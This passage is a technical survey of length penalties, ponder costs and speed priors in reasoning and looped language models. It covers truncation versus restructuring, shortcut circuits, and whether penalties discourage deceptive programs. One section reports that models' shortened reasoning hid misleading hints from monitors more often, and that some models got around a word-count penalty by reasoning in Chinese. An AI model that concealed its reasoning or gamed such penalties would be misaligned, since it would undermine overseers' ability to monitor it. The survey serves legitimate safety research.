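No one has released a version of Ouro trained without its penalty, but pairs of models trained with and without a penalty are common among those that write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Each token takes one full pass through the network, so the tokens are the steps. Researchers can take a public reasoning model, train it further with a penalty on length, and compare the result with the original.

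The penalised models usually do better than the original models do when their reasoning is cut to the same length, so truncation alone can't explain the penalty's effect. However, much of the gain may come from leaving out text that didn't help the model reach the answer.

### A reward with a price on length

The penalty enters through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, add a target length to each problem ("Think for 1,000 tokens") and use the reward

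$$r = \text{correct} - 0.0003 \times |\text{target} - n|$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $n$ is the number of tokens. Suppose the target is 1,000 tokens and the model makes four attempts.

| Attempt | Tokens | Answer | Reward | Compared with the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1,000 | Right | 1.0 | +0.55 |
| B | 2,000 | Right | 0.7 | +0.25 |
| C | 4,000 | Right | 0.1 | −0.35 |
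| D | 1,000 | Wrong | 0.0 | −0.45 |

Training makes every token of A and B more likely and every token of C and D less likely. It pushes C down almost as strongly as D, although C's answer is right.

In written reasoning, the same network predicts both the reasoning and the token that ends it. With no separate halting gate to adjust, the length penalty trains the weights that do the reasoning. The result could still be truncation, if the model learns to write the same text and stop sooner.

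### How much truncation alone can save

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how early the answer settles in two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. They trained probes to predict, from the model's internal states partway through the reasoning, which of four options it would choose. They then stopped the reasoning at the first point where a probe was at least 95% confident and took the probe's prediction as the answer. This only truncates the reasoning, because the model's weights did not change. The figures below come from a summary, also titled *Reasoning Theater*, by Goodfire, the company behind the study.

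| Model | Benchmark | Tokens saved | Share of original accuracy kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS | MMLU-Redux | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS | GPQA-Diamond | 26.1% | 98.2% |

MMLU-Redux, a checked version of the MMLU exam, mostly tests recall. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses to it, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from the first step to the last. GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that take several steps of reasoning, and on these the probe started near chance and improved gradually during the response. Accepting 80% confidence on these questions raised the saving to 50% and kept 97% of the accuracy. Difficulty also depends on the model, since smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 settled later on the same MMLU-Redux questions.

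A penalised model whose text gets a third shorter on hard questions, with no loss of accuracy, may have learned only a stopping rule. But stopping early removes only the text after the answer settles, so any repetition before that point remains. Reading one of four options from an internal state is also much easier than reading a long number or a program.

### Trained models against shortened ones

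The usual way to cut a reasoning model short is *budget forcing*, from the 2025 method s1. When the text reaches a limit, the researcher inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model has to answer. Aggarwal and Welleck applied this to the 1.5-billion-parameter model they had trained L1 from. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 was 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than the shortened model, more than double its score.

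Part of that gap comes from the interruption. *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes small models that kept correcting themselves after being prompted for a final answer, until they ran out of tokens mid-sentence. Such a response counts as wrong even if the model had already found the right answer. A probe that detects the answer the model had settled on would be a fairer baseline.

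At greater lengths, the version of L1 trained on the reward above was about one point less accurate than the same starting model trained without length targets. L1-Max, a version that may use fewer tokens than its limit, was as accurate as the model trained without length targets.

Another comparison avoids interruptions by using models that write short answers anyway. These are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

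| Model | Tokens | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 752 | 41.0% |
| L1-Max | 720 | 46.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 824 | 41.2% |
| L1-Max | 866 | 48.5% |
| GPT-4o | 840 | 45.6% |
| L1-Max | 816 | 47.8% |

L1-Max outperforms the larger models despite having only 1.5 billion parameters. But its starting model had already been trained at length in mathematical reasoning, and the table doesn't separate the effect of that training from the effect of the penalty.

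*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) applied budget forcing to several penalised models, cutting off their reasoning at limits from 500 to 8,000 tokens. L1-Max did best at the tightest limits. Models trained with LASER-D, whose length allowance depends on a problem's difficulty, did well at moderate limits and on harder questions. Because every model had the same limits, these differences suggest that how a penalty sets its budget affects what the model writes before the cutoff.

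### A cut-off at 4,000 tokens

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, used a simpler penalty, in which any response over 4,000 tokens gets no reward. Across five mathematics benchmarks, average response length fell by 77% in a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and by 69% in a 7-billion-parameter version. A variant with a limit of 2,000 tokens on easier problems increased these reductions to 80% and 73%. The table shows the basic version's results on AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition problems, and on the easier MATH benchmark.

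| Model | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens | MATH accuracy | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original 1.5B | 29.8% | 16,916 | 84.3% | 5,500 |
| DLER 1.5B | 34.4% | 3,551 | 87.0% | 1,652 |
| Original 7B | 55.4% | 13,241 | 93.6% | 3,999 |
| DLER 7B | 55.6% | 3,230 | 94.2% | 1,634 |

In earlier work, models trained with length cut-offs had lost accuracy, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the training method. At the start of training, all 16 attempts at nearly half of the problems received no reward, mostly because they ran over the limit, so those problems gave no useful signal. With the standard method, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling. It recovered fully after they changed how training scales the rewards, how far it may shift the probabilities of unlikely tokens, and which problems it uses. A fall in accuracy under a length penalty is therefore weak evidence that short reasoning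 can't solve the problems.

Liu and colleagues also cut off the original and trained models at 4,000 and 5,000 tokens. The trained models solved more problems in every comparison, on both AIME 2024 and a set of olympiad problems. This test is close to a forced exit, although the original models were again at a disadvantage because the limit cut them off before they finished.

The results for repeated attempts suggest that the answers themselves changed. The next table shows the share of AIME 2024 problems that each 7B model solved at least once.

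| Attempts per problem | Original 7B | DLER 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55.4% | 55.6% |
| 4 | 77.8% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 83.3% | 75.2% |

Stopping each attempt once its answer had settled would have left these numbers unchanged, and so would dropping text that had no influence on the answer. Instead, the trained model's successes fall on fewer problems. It may have lost some of the long explorations that occasionally found a solution. But training on correctness alone might also narrow the range of answers, and telling the two apart would take a model trained in the same way without the cut-off. (The short attempts are still the better bargain in time. DLER reached 83.3% with 256 attempts in 85 seconds per problem, while the original needed 221 seconds for its 16.)

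### Uniform penalties on hard problems

A length penalty that treats all problems alike can reduce accuracy mostly on the hard ones. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 with a version trained on L1's reward. On MATH-500, the penalised model's text was 42% shorter and its accuracy fell from 93.0% to 91.9%. On the harder AIME 2024, its text was 62% shorter and its accuracy fell from 52.3% to 43.5%.

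Li and colleagues instead penalise the steps that contribute least. They divide the reasoning into chunks and measure the gain $g_k$ from each chunk $k$, which is how much it raises the log-probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. A response of length $L$ that exceeds the median length of the correct responses, $L_{\text{target}}$, gets a total penalty of

$$P = \lambda\,\frac{L - L_{\text{target}}}{L_{\text{target}}}$$

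which the method divides among the chunks with weights

$$w_k \propto e^{-g_k/\tau}$$

Suppose a response has 6,000 tokens, the target is 4,000, and $\lambda$ and $\tau$ are both 1. The total penalty is 0.5. If the response has two chunks with gains of 2 and 0, the first gets 0.06 of the penalty and the second gets 0.44. The target comes from correct responses to the same problem, so harder problems usually get a higher target.

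With this penalty, the 1.5B model's average length fell by 64.3% and its accuracy rose from 47.7% to 53.4%. The 7B model's length fell by about half, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose to 56.5%. Other designs have similar aims. *APR* (2026) penalises redundant structure instead of total length. *ExpThink* (2026) adapts its training to the difficulty of each problem, and it shortened responses by up to 77% while improving accuracy.

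The loss of accuracy under L1's reward must depend partly on how training gets the model to shorten its text. The penalised model used about 4,000 tokens on AIME 2024, but DLER kept its accuracy there with about 3,200, using the same cut-off for every problem, so a short text can be enough for these problems.

### Did the model drop filler or change its method?

*AALC* (2025) tracked how often two models backtracked, verified their work, set subgoals and enumerated cases in their written responses as they trained under a length penalty. All four behaviours became less frequent as the responses got shorter.

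In DLER's 7B model, training cut the average AIME 2024 response from 461 steps to 118, and words such as "Wait", "However" and "Alternatively" from 207 to 51. The rate of these words changed little, from about 0.45 per step to 0.43, so overall the model seems to take fewer steps of much the same kind. In correct responses, though, the rate fell from 0.35 to 0.26, which suggests the model hesitates somewhat less when it reaches a right answer.

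L1 changes its mix of reasoning more clearly, and it uses the same weights at every budget. Words for checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent, relative to length, in its 4,096-token responses as in its 512-token ones. Most words for exploring alternatives were relatively more common in the short responses. L1 gets its budget in the prompt before it starts writing, as a fixed-horizon procedure requires, and it appears to do most of its checking in long runs.

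Less checking matters only if the checks were useful. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realisations were about half as common per step when the probe's confidence was high throughout. So these passages often accompany real uncertainty, and a model that dropped them indiscriminately would probably make more mistakes.

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compared responses that follow the same plan but differ in length. In ordinary samples from one model, longer responses were less accurate (a correlation of −0.25), largely because harder problems led to longer attempts. Among responses with the same plan, the correlation almost vanished in models trained to reason. Elaboration and restatement were about as common in correct responses as in incorrect ones, but checking was more common in correct ones. A length penalty could therefore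 remove a lot of restatement without changing the plan or reducing accuracy.

A length penalty could also favour better plans that the model already had. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) sampled several responses to each question from models trained without a length penalty. The shortest responses were 25% to 50% shorter than a random one and, on the mathematics benchmarks, 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points more accurate on average. A reward for short correct answers makes these responses more common. That would improve accuracy at equal length without teaching the model a new method, though DLER's 70% cut in length is larger than the reduction from picking the shortest of a few samples.

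When there is little filler to remove, the same kind of penalty clearly hurts accuracy. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports on a 1-billion-parameter model that wrote an average of only 78 tokens per grade-school mathematics problem. A penalty of 0.005 per token cut this to 29 tokens within 50 training steps, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. The penalty was too large relative to what each token contributed to accuracy, so the average reward still rose, from about 0.15 to 0.21. The average penalty per problem fell by 0.245, which outweighed the 0.183 drop in accuracy.

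Length penalties don't reliably remove the filler first, either. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) trained a probe to recognise reasoning that continues after the model could already give the right answer. On programming problems, a length penalty shortened the reasoning by 8%, but the share of responses that the probe flagged rose from 27% to 37%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the rise may be due to chance, but there was clearly no large improvement. Withholding the reward from flagged responses cut the share to 8%, although the text was only 4% shorter than without this filter.

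Dropping filler is strictly a form of restructuring, because each token changes the states that follow, but for most purposes it is a much smaller change than a new way of solving the problem. The gains at equal length fit this smaller change well, though DLER's losses over repeated attempts suggest that at least some of the missing text mattered. The counts also can't rule out that some of the missing work now happens inside the passes that produce the remaining tokens.

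### Does the shorter text still explain the answer?

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three models on competition mathematics with three kinds of length pressure: a hard cut-off, L1's target length with three different budgets, and a reward for responses shorter than other attempts at the same problem. That gives 15 trained models or settings to compare with the originals.

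They first tested whether the reasoning helps an observer predict the model's behaviour. The observer, another language model, sees the answer to one question and predicts the answer to a similar one, with and without the reasoning text. If $a_{\text{no}}$ and $a_{\text{cot}}$ are its accuracies without and with the text, the score is

$$\frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}$$

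An observer who improves from 60% to 72% closes 12 of the 40 missing points, for a score of 30%. The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, but the size of the change did not follow the amount of shortening.

| Model | Length pressure | Text shorter by | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo3-7B | Target length | About 70% | 38.4% | About 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | Relative to other attempts | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
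| Qwen3-8B | Relative to other attempts | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |

The main cause was less consistent answers from the trained models. When predicting diabetes from patient records, the original Olmo model answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the others. After training with a 1,000-token target, it answered yes in 91% of samples for the diabetic group, about half for patients with prediabetic levels, and a quarter for those with normal levels. It still described glucose as the main factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose levels reliably.

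Removing filler wouldn't have changed those answers, so the training altered how the model decides, on a task far from the mathematics it trained on. The penalty may not have caused all of this change. The comparison is with the original models, and further training on mathematics without a length penalty could have had some of the same effect.

The second test inserted a misleading influence into the question and measured whether a monitor could detect it from the reasoning. The monitor could still tell from shortened reasoning when a model had adapted its answer to the user's views. On medical questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, most settings lowered the detection score only a little, but the 512-token target lowered it by more than 0.2 in all three models. Among Qwen3-8B responses that followed the hint, the share whose reasoning seemed to ignore it rose from 6% to 40%. In Qwen3-4B,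 the reasoning more often mentioned the hint but presented it as agreeing with a clinical argument.

The losses tracked how much training had shortened each model's output relative to its original length. Absolute length was a poor guide. Olmo with the 512-token target wrote more than Qwen3-8B did after training with the hard cut-off, but its detection score was 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B.

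Earlier results were mixed. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that a word-count penalty had no consistent effect on monitoring, although some models got around the count by reasoning in Chinese. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) found that penalizing reasoning above a fixed length made monitoring harder in toy tasks.

Shorter text can also be easier to follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that long-winded reasoning hinders weaker models that oversee stronger ones, and it treats repetition and frequent changes of direction as obstacles for the reader. But compression can do harm outside the reasoning itself. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, found that compression often made models less safe, more prone to hallucination or less robust across languages. Different compression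 methods did different kinds of damage, so the number of tokens removed can't be the only cause.

Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared frontier models in *Capable yet Parsimonious* and found that GPT-6 Astra writes shorter, denser reasoning than the others and leaves out elementary steps. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did, though OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports no sign of reasoning hidden in unrelated text. None of this evidence connects these differences to a length penalty.

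### Learning to stop without words

In *latent reasoning*, a model feeds its last internal state back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word. *Learning When to Stop* (Ning, Kuo and Gomes, 2025) added a small stopping gate to such a model, built from the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and trained it with reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics.

Their reward favours shorter reasoning only when all sampled answers to a question are correct. If some are wrong, it favours the longer correct answers. The penalty's coefficient is 0.0001, but the training method takes each reward's distance from the average for that question's answers and divides it by the spread of those rewards. When every answer is correct, the rewards differ only because of length, so even a tiny coefficient can have a strong effect.

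| Model | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reasoning | 0 | 26.5% |
| Six latent steps | 8.0 | 49.7% |
| The same after reinforcement learning | 3.8 | 50.1% |
| Variable number of latent steps | 10.3 | 51.4% |
| The same after reinforcement learning | 3.9 | 48.1% |

In each latent model, two tokens only mark the beginning and end of the reasoning. Not counting these, the first model went from six latent steps to an average of 1.8 and kept its accuracy, while the second lost 3.3 points.

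Reinforcement learning updated both the core and the gate, so the first result could be truncation or restructuring. Forcing the original model to answer after one or two latent steps would show whether it had computed the answer by then.

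## Can a network move its work to where the penalty does not count it?

A network can lower a halting penalty by fitting more work into each step instead of doing less work overall. Computing the parity of 16 bits (whether they contain an odd or even number of ones) shows how much this can reduce the penalty.

One method keeps a running result. It compares the first two bits and writes 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, then compares that result with the third bit, and so on. This takes 15 comparisons, one after another. A pairwise method splits the bits into pairs, compares the bits within every pair at once, and then pairs up the results.

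| Round | Comparisons made at once | Results left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

The pairwise method also makes 15 comparisons, but it needs only four rounds. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, the total penalty is 0.15 for the running method and 0.04 for the pairwise method.

Saving steps can even increase the number of operations. Suppose the network has to report the parity after every bit. The running method gets all the answers from the same 15 comparisons. A standard parallel method combines each position's result with the result one place back, then two, then four, then eight. This still takes only four rounds, but it uses 15 + 14 + 12 + 8 = 49 comparisons.

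### Which tasks allow it

Pairing works for parity because the bits can be grouped in any way. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved that it works for every finite automaton, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and switches between a limited number of states. A network can work out what symbols 8 and 9 together would do to every possible state without first computing the machine's state after symbol 7. It can then combine the resulting tables in pairs. The number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and for many automata a fixed number is enough.

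Using fewer layers can require a much wider network. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, studied networks that combine $k$ operations, such as the turns of a Rubik's Cube, into one. A recurrent network can do this in $k$ steps and a deep network in about $\log_2 k$ layers, while the two-layer networks they analysed need a width on the order of $2^k$. For 16 operations, that means 16 steps, 4 layers, or a width of roughly 65,000.

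Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2026) proved in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that a transformer needs at least two layers to compute parity. Liu and colleagues had described a one-layer method, but their layer gets wider as the string gets longer, which probably explains why the results differ.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proved that a looped network can do all this even though it uses the same weights in every round. The construction runs a block of eight layers about $\log_2 n$ times on an input of $n$ symbols, then runs nine final layers. The block runs about four times for 16 symbols and ten times for 1,024.

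They also describe a looped transformer that decides whether a path connects two points in a graph. Each loop doubles the length of the paths it can detect by checking every midpoint between every pair of points. It needs only seven loops for 100 points, but each loop checks a million combinations. An ordinary step-by-step search would look at each of the 10,000 possible connections at most once. A penalty per loop would therefore favour the method that does far more work.

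The architecture can prevent a network from moving its work to where the penalty does not count it. In Chen's graph experiments, information could travel only one edge per step, so no training could have shortened the run. The looped transformer in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* has a reach of $3^L$ after $L$ loops, or 81 after four.

### What ordinary transformers learn

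Training does find shallow solutions. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs got more than 99% right on new strings of the same kind, though training was unstable and many runs did worse. A network with 16 layers can't process 100 symbols one per layer, so the successful networks must have learned a solution with fewer sequential steps.

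In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to follow three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements. A network that works step by step would have computed about $l$ of the intermediate orders after layer $l$, while one that combines rearrangements in pairs would have computed about $2^l$. Probes of the models' internal states showed roughly exponential growth, and swapping those states between inputs gave the matching pattern. Some of the models first computed whether the overall rearrangement was odd or even, then found the rest pairwise. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation in any of the models.

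Merrill and Sabharwal measured how many layers a network needs in practice to track rearrangements of five objects. Among their best runs, each doubling of the sequence length required about 4.8 more layers. Doubling the width of a six-layer network let it handle sequences only about seven symbols longer.

### More work in each loop

Looped transformers seem to relocate work in a different way. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained them to combine rearrangements of four objects and report the result after each one. The networks worked through the sequence from beginning to end, processing a fixed number of symbols per loop that depended on how many loops they had in training. The last column of the table gives the share they completed on sequences of 64 symbols, twice the training length, when given two and a half times the usual number of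 loops.

| Loops in training | Symbols completed per loop | Share of 64 symbols completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two per symbol | 0.51 | 55% |
| One per symbol | 1.00 | 98% |
| One for every two symbols | 2.00 | 19% |
| One for every four symbols | 4.00 | 0% |

These networks did only as much work per loop as the budget required. When Zhang and colleagues disturbed the state at one position, the damage spread only to later positions that the network had not yet completed, so the network was using its intermediate results.

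They also changed the budget of networks that had already learned the task, which is closer to adding a halting penalty to a trained network. Four networks trained with one loop per symbol continued training with about eight loops for 32 symbols. All four learned the task under the new budget, and their typical speed rose from 1.0 to 2.4 symbols per loop. Loosening the budget of fast networks slowed them from 2.4 to 1.2. The cores had changed, since an unchanged core would have kept its speed and, under the tighter budget, left the late symbols unfinished.

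Parity was an exception. Even with a very loose budget, the networks never handled fewer than 1 to 1.5 bits per loop, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to attention combining several bits without extra loops. Packing several operations into a step is therefore not always a response to time pressure.

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) compared three models that each ran 32 layers in total, as 2 layers 16 times, 4 layers 8 times, or 8 layers 4 times. The task lists the links of a 16-node ring in random order, and the network has to follow up to 15 links from a given node.

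On questions that require eight links, the 16-loop model followed about one link per loop in two of three runs and finished by loop 12. The 8-loop model also followed about one link per loop. The 4-loop model followed several links within single loops and had the answer by the end of the fourth. A per-loop penalty would penalize the 16-loop model four times as much as the 4-loop model, though both run 32 layers in total.

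To check whether the 8-loop model used these intermediate nodes, Sesodia and colleagues replaced its state partway through with the state from a question about the same ring but a different starting node. The model then finished the other question's walk and gave that question's answer. In two of three runs, this always happened if the swap came after the second loop. In the third run, the swap had to come after the sixth loop for this to happen every time.

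None of these networks had a halting gate or a penalty. Their results show that each loop can do more work when there are fewer loops, but a penalty would first have to make the network stop earlier. There is also little evidence yet of such step-by-step work in large looped models. Sesodia and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found only limited signs of it in Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter language model. They suspect that the study may have missed some of the work because it read the states through the model's own output layers. Huginn was also trained with a varying number of loops, so it had no fixed budget to adapt to.

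### Longer and unusual inputs

The shallow solutions are often fragile. Liu and colleagues' parity networks failed on strings with an unusual number of ones, even at lengths seen in training. The networks probably count the ones and then look up whether the count is odd or even, and random training strings rarely contain very few or very many ones. Recurrent networks, which can update a single bit as they read, made no such mistakes, and neither did transformers that wrote down each state in turn and gave more weight to recent tokens.

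Longer inputs cause similar trouble. Li and colleagues' models were almost perfect up to about the training length and then failed abruptly, and those that first computed the odd-or-even shortcut generally failed at shorter lengths. Zhang and colleagues' tightly budgeted networks recovered some late symbols when they ran for longer, but further loops made the answers worse. On 32 symbols, average accuracy rose to 97% after 16 loops and fell to 78% after 48.

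A shallow network may also learn an approximation that leaves out part of the work. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) reports that a transformer trained to evaluate trees of prerequisites got 75 to 80% right on shallow trees and about 68% on trees six levels deep. Shuffling the leaves disrupts the structure that determines the right answer, but it did not change the transformer's accuracy. The transformer had apparently learned to use overall totals rather than the tree's structure.

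If a halting penalty lowers the step count and the network stays accurate on familiar inputs, it is useful to test the network on longer and unusual ones. Failure on those inputs doesn't prove that the network moved its work to where the penalty doesn't count it, because Zhang and colleagues' slowest networks, which used two loops per symbol, also did poorly on long sequences.

### Removing the written steps

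Written reasoning can move inside the network too. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) began with models that write out their working. For 12 × 34, such a model writes 48 + 360 before answering 408. They then removed a few tokens from the start of the working, trained the models to manage without them, and repeated this until the models answered directly.

GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers this way with 99% accuracy. The written working had taken about 246 tokens. The same model trained from the start without working got 0% on this task and 29% on four-digit numbers.

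The gains on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, were smaller.

| Model | With written steps | Steps gradually removed | Trained without steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 41% | 30% | 13% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44% | 35% | 17% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 74% | 31% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 51% | 38% |

Phi-3 kept almost none of the benefit of its written steps, and Mistral kept a little under half. Training was also slow and unreliable. Removing 8 tokens per pass through the data worked for seven-digit multiplication, but removing 16 made training fail. On nine-digit numbers, two runs differed only in their random seed, and one succeeded while the other failed. On eleven-digit numbers, the model still needed some written steps, though it stayed above 70% accuracy at four times the speed of full written reasoning.

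Removing tokens from the end of the working first gave much worse results than removing them from the beginning first. Deng and colleagues suspect that the model can spread the early steps over the tokens of the question, which it has to process anyway. The late steps depend on the earlier ones, and few positions are left in which to compute them.

The nine-digit model answers 11 times faster than the version that writes out its steps, so moving the work reduced running time in this case. The moved work used capacity in passes the model was already making. Deng and colleagues forced the model to drop its written steps, whereas a length penalty leaves open which steps the model drops, so a penalised model may not move its work in the same way.

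Large reasoning models also do some work before they write anything. Boppana and colleagues could often use probes to decode the answer to a recall question from the first reasoning step, but they could not do this for harder science questions.

### Enlarging the later outputs

A network might also evade the penalty by enlarging the outputs of later steps to offset their small weights. This was the objection on LessWrong to using Adaptive Computation Time (ACT) as a speed prior.

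Suppose the right answer is 1, and the network needs two steps to find it. The gate gives the steps weights of 0.95 and 0.05. If their outputs are 0 and 1, the blend is 0.05, which is badly wrong. But if the second output is 20, the blend is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 20 = 1, and the loss on the answer is zero.

A network can offset a step's small weight by enlarging that step's output only if the objective averages outputs. PonderNet and Ouro average losses, so each output is compared with the target separately. Suppose the target is 1, and the network outputs 0 with weight 0.95 and then 20 with weight 0.05. The outputs average to 1, but the average squared error is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 361 = 19, which is 20 times the 0.95 it would be if the second output were 1. Enlarging an output also fails if the network averages probabilities, because no step can give the right answer a probability above 1.

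The network's gain also depends on what the penalty measures. With these weights the expected number of steps is 1.05, although the network runs two. When Graves penalised the expected number, he saw networks exploit this gap. His usual ponder cost counts the steps that actually run, so it is 2.05 here and can't fall below 2 while the second step runs. An even blend would give 2.5, so enlarging the output lowers the ponder cost by at most half a step.

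A commenter asked in a follow-up whether this would be easy, given that the later steps use the same weights as the earlier ones. The tentative reply was that the network might keep a count of its steps. A counter would be enough, but the network may not need one. If the core doubles the size of its state at every step, the fifth output is 16 times as large as the first, even though the weights stay the same. A normalisation layer just before the output, which most transformers have, would remove that growth. Shared weights therefore make the trick harder in some designs but don't rule it out.

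### Measuring the work inside a step

Packing and pairwise combination both change the core's internal states, so moving work in these ways restructures the computation. This doesn't necessarily reduce the total amount of computation, and detecting it requires measurements within the steps.

Zhang and colleagues' *convergence time*, the first loop after which the answer at a given position no longer changes, helps to estimate the number of operations per step. A single input length may not be enough. A core that handles four symbols per loop and a core that combines symbols in pairs both finish 16 symbols in four loops, but longer inputs tell the two apart.

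| Symbols | One per loop | Four per loop | Pairwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 16 loops | 4 loops | 4 loops |
| 32 | 32 loops | 8 loops | 5 loops |
| 64 | 64 loops | 16 loops | 6 loops |

Convergence time misses any work that doesn't show in the answers. A researcher could also measure active width, the number of separate results a step updates. One way is to undo a step's changes to the state one part at a time and count how many reversals change the final answer. In the parity example, the running method updates one result per step, while the first pairwise round updates eight.

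Probes can look for results that only a parallel method would produce. For example, the pairwise method computes the parity of the last two bits in its first round, whereas the running method never computes it. But a probe can miss work stored in a form it can't read. Sesodia and colleagues also trained an ordinary 32-layer transformer that solved their task. When it had to follow four links, their probes found none of the nodes along the way in the first 25 layers, then all of them, including the answer, between layers 26 and 30. The first 25 layers may have been preparing those results or doing very little.

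## Does a ponder cost work as a speed prior?

A ponder cost is at best a weak speed prior. A speed prior favours whole programs that run fast, whereas a ponder cost counts only the steps that one network takes on its training inputs. Extra computation within a single step doesn't raise the count, and neither does computation that happens only after training. Both gaps weaken the hope that penalising computation would make deceptive programs less likely.

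### Levin's complexity and Schmidhuber's prior

The speed prior comes from the theory of prediction. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting data by considering every program that could have produced it and giving shorter programs more weight. No algorithm can compute these weights exactly. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, describes a computable alternative due largely to Leonid Levin, which also counts running time. The Levin complexity of an output $x$ is

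$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\, l(p) + \log_2 t(p,x) \,\}$$

where $l(p)$ is the length in bits of a program $p$ that produces $x$, and $t(p,x)$ is the time it takes. Suppose a 20-bit program produces $x$ in 1,024 steps and a 25-bit program does it in 8. Their costs are 20 + 10 = 30 and 25 + 3 = 28, so the longer program is cheaper. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit.

Jürgen Schmidhuber built a prior on this idea in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). His procedure runs all programs in phases, and a program of length $l$ gets $2^{i-l}$ instructions in phase $i$. The 25-bit program therefore finishes in phase 28 and the 20-bit program in phase 30. Each phase has half the weight of the one before, so programs that finish late contribute little. Schmidhuber applied the prior to physics, asking what to expect in a universe computed by some program, and concluded that short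 futures are more likely than long ones. *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) presented the idea as a general method of prediction.

*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) compares this prior with a new variant. Under both priors, every program that produces $x$ adds a term to the probability of $x$. The table gives these terms for the two example programs, ignoring constant factors.

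| Prior | Term for each program | 20 bits, 1,024 steps | 25 bits, 8 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filan and colleagues' variant | $2^{-l}/t$ | $2^{-30}$ | $2^{-28}$ |
| Schmidhuber's prior | $2^{-2l}/t$ | $2^{-50}$ | $2^{-53}$ |

The variant gives the faster program four times the weight of the slower one. Schmidhuber's prior counts length twice and gives the slower program eight times the weight of the faster one. So even the formal speed priors weigh both speed and simplicity, and they can rank the same programs differently. For long outputs, both favor the faster program. If two programs take $n$ and $n^2$ steps to print $n$ symbols, the slower one's relative weight shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

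Levin's cost covers a whole program, from its first instruction to the end of its output. The machine executes one instruction at a time, so any extra work adds to the running time. In a halting network, by contrast, one step can contain billions of operations, and the ponder cost counts it as one. Levin's cost also grows with the logarithm of the running time, while the ponder cost grows linearly with the number of steps. Going from 4 steps to 6 adds 0.58 to Levin's cost, and going from 1,000 to 1,002 adds only 0.003. A ponder cost of 0.01 per step adds 0.02 in both cases.

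### Why deception might take longer

Alignment researchers use "speed prior" more loosely, to mean any preference in training for faster programs. Paul Christiano asked in *Open question* (2018) whether the smallest circuit for a task is always free of hidden subprograms with their own aims. If it were, and training could find such circuits, penalising computation would be enough to rule out deception.

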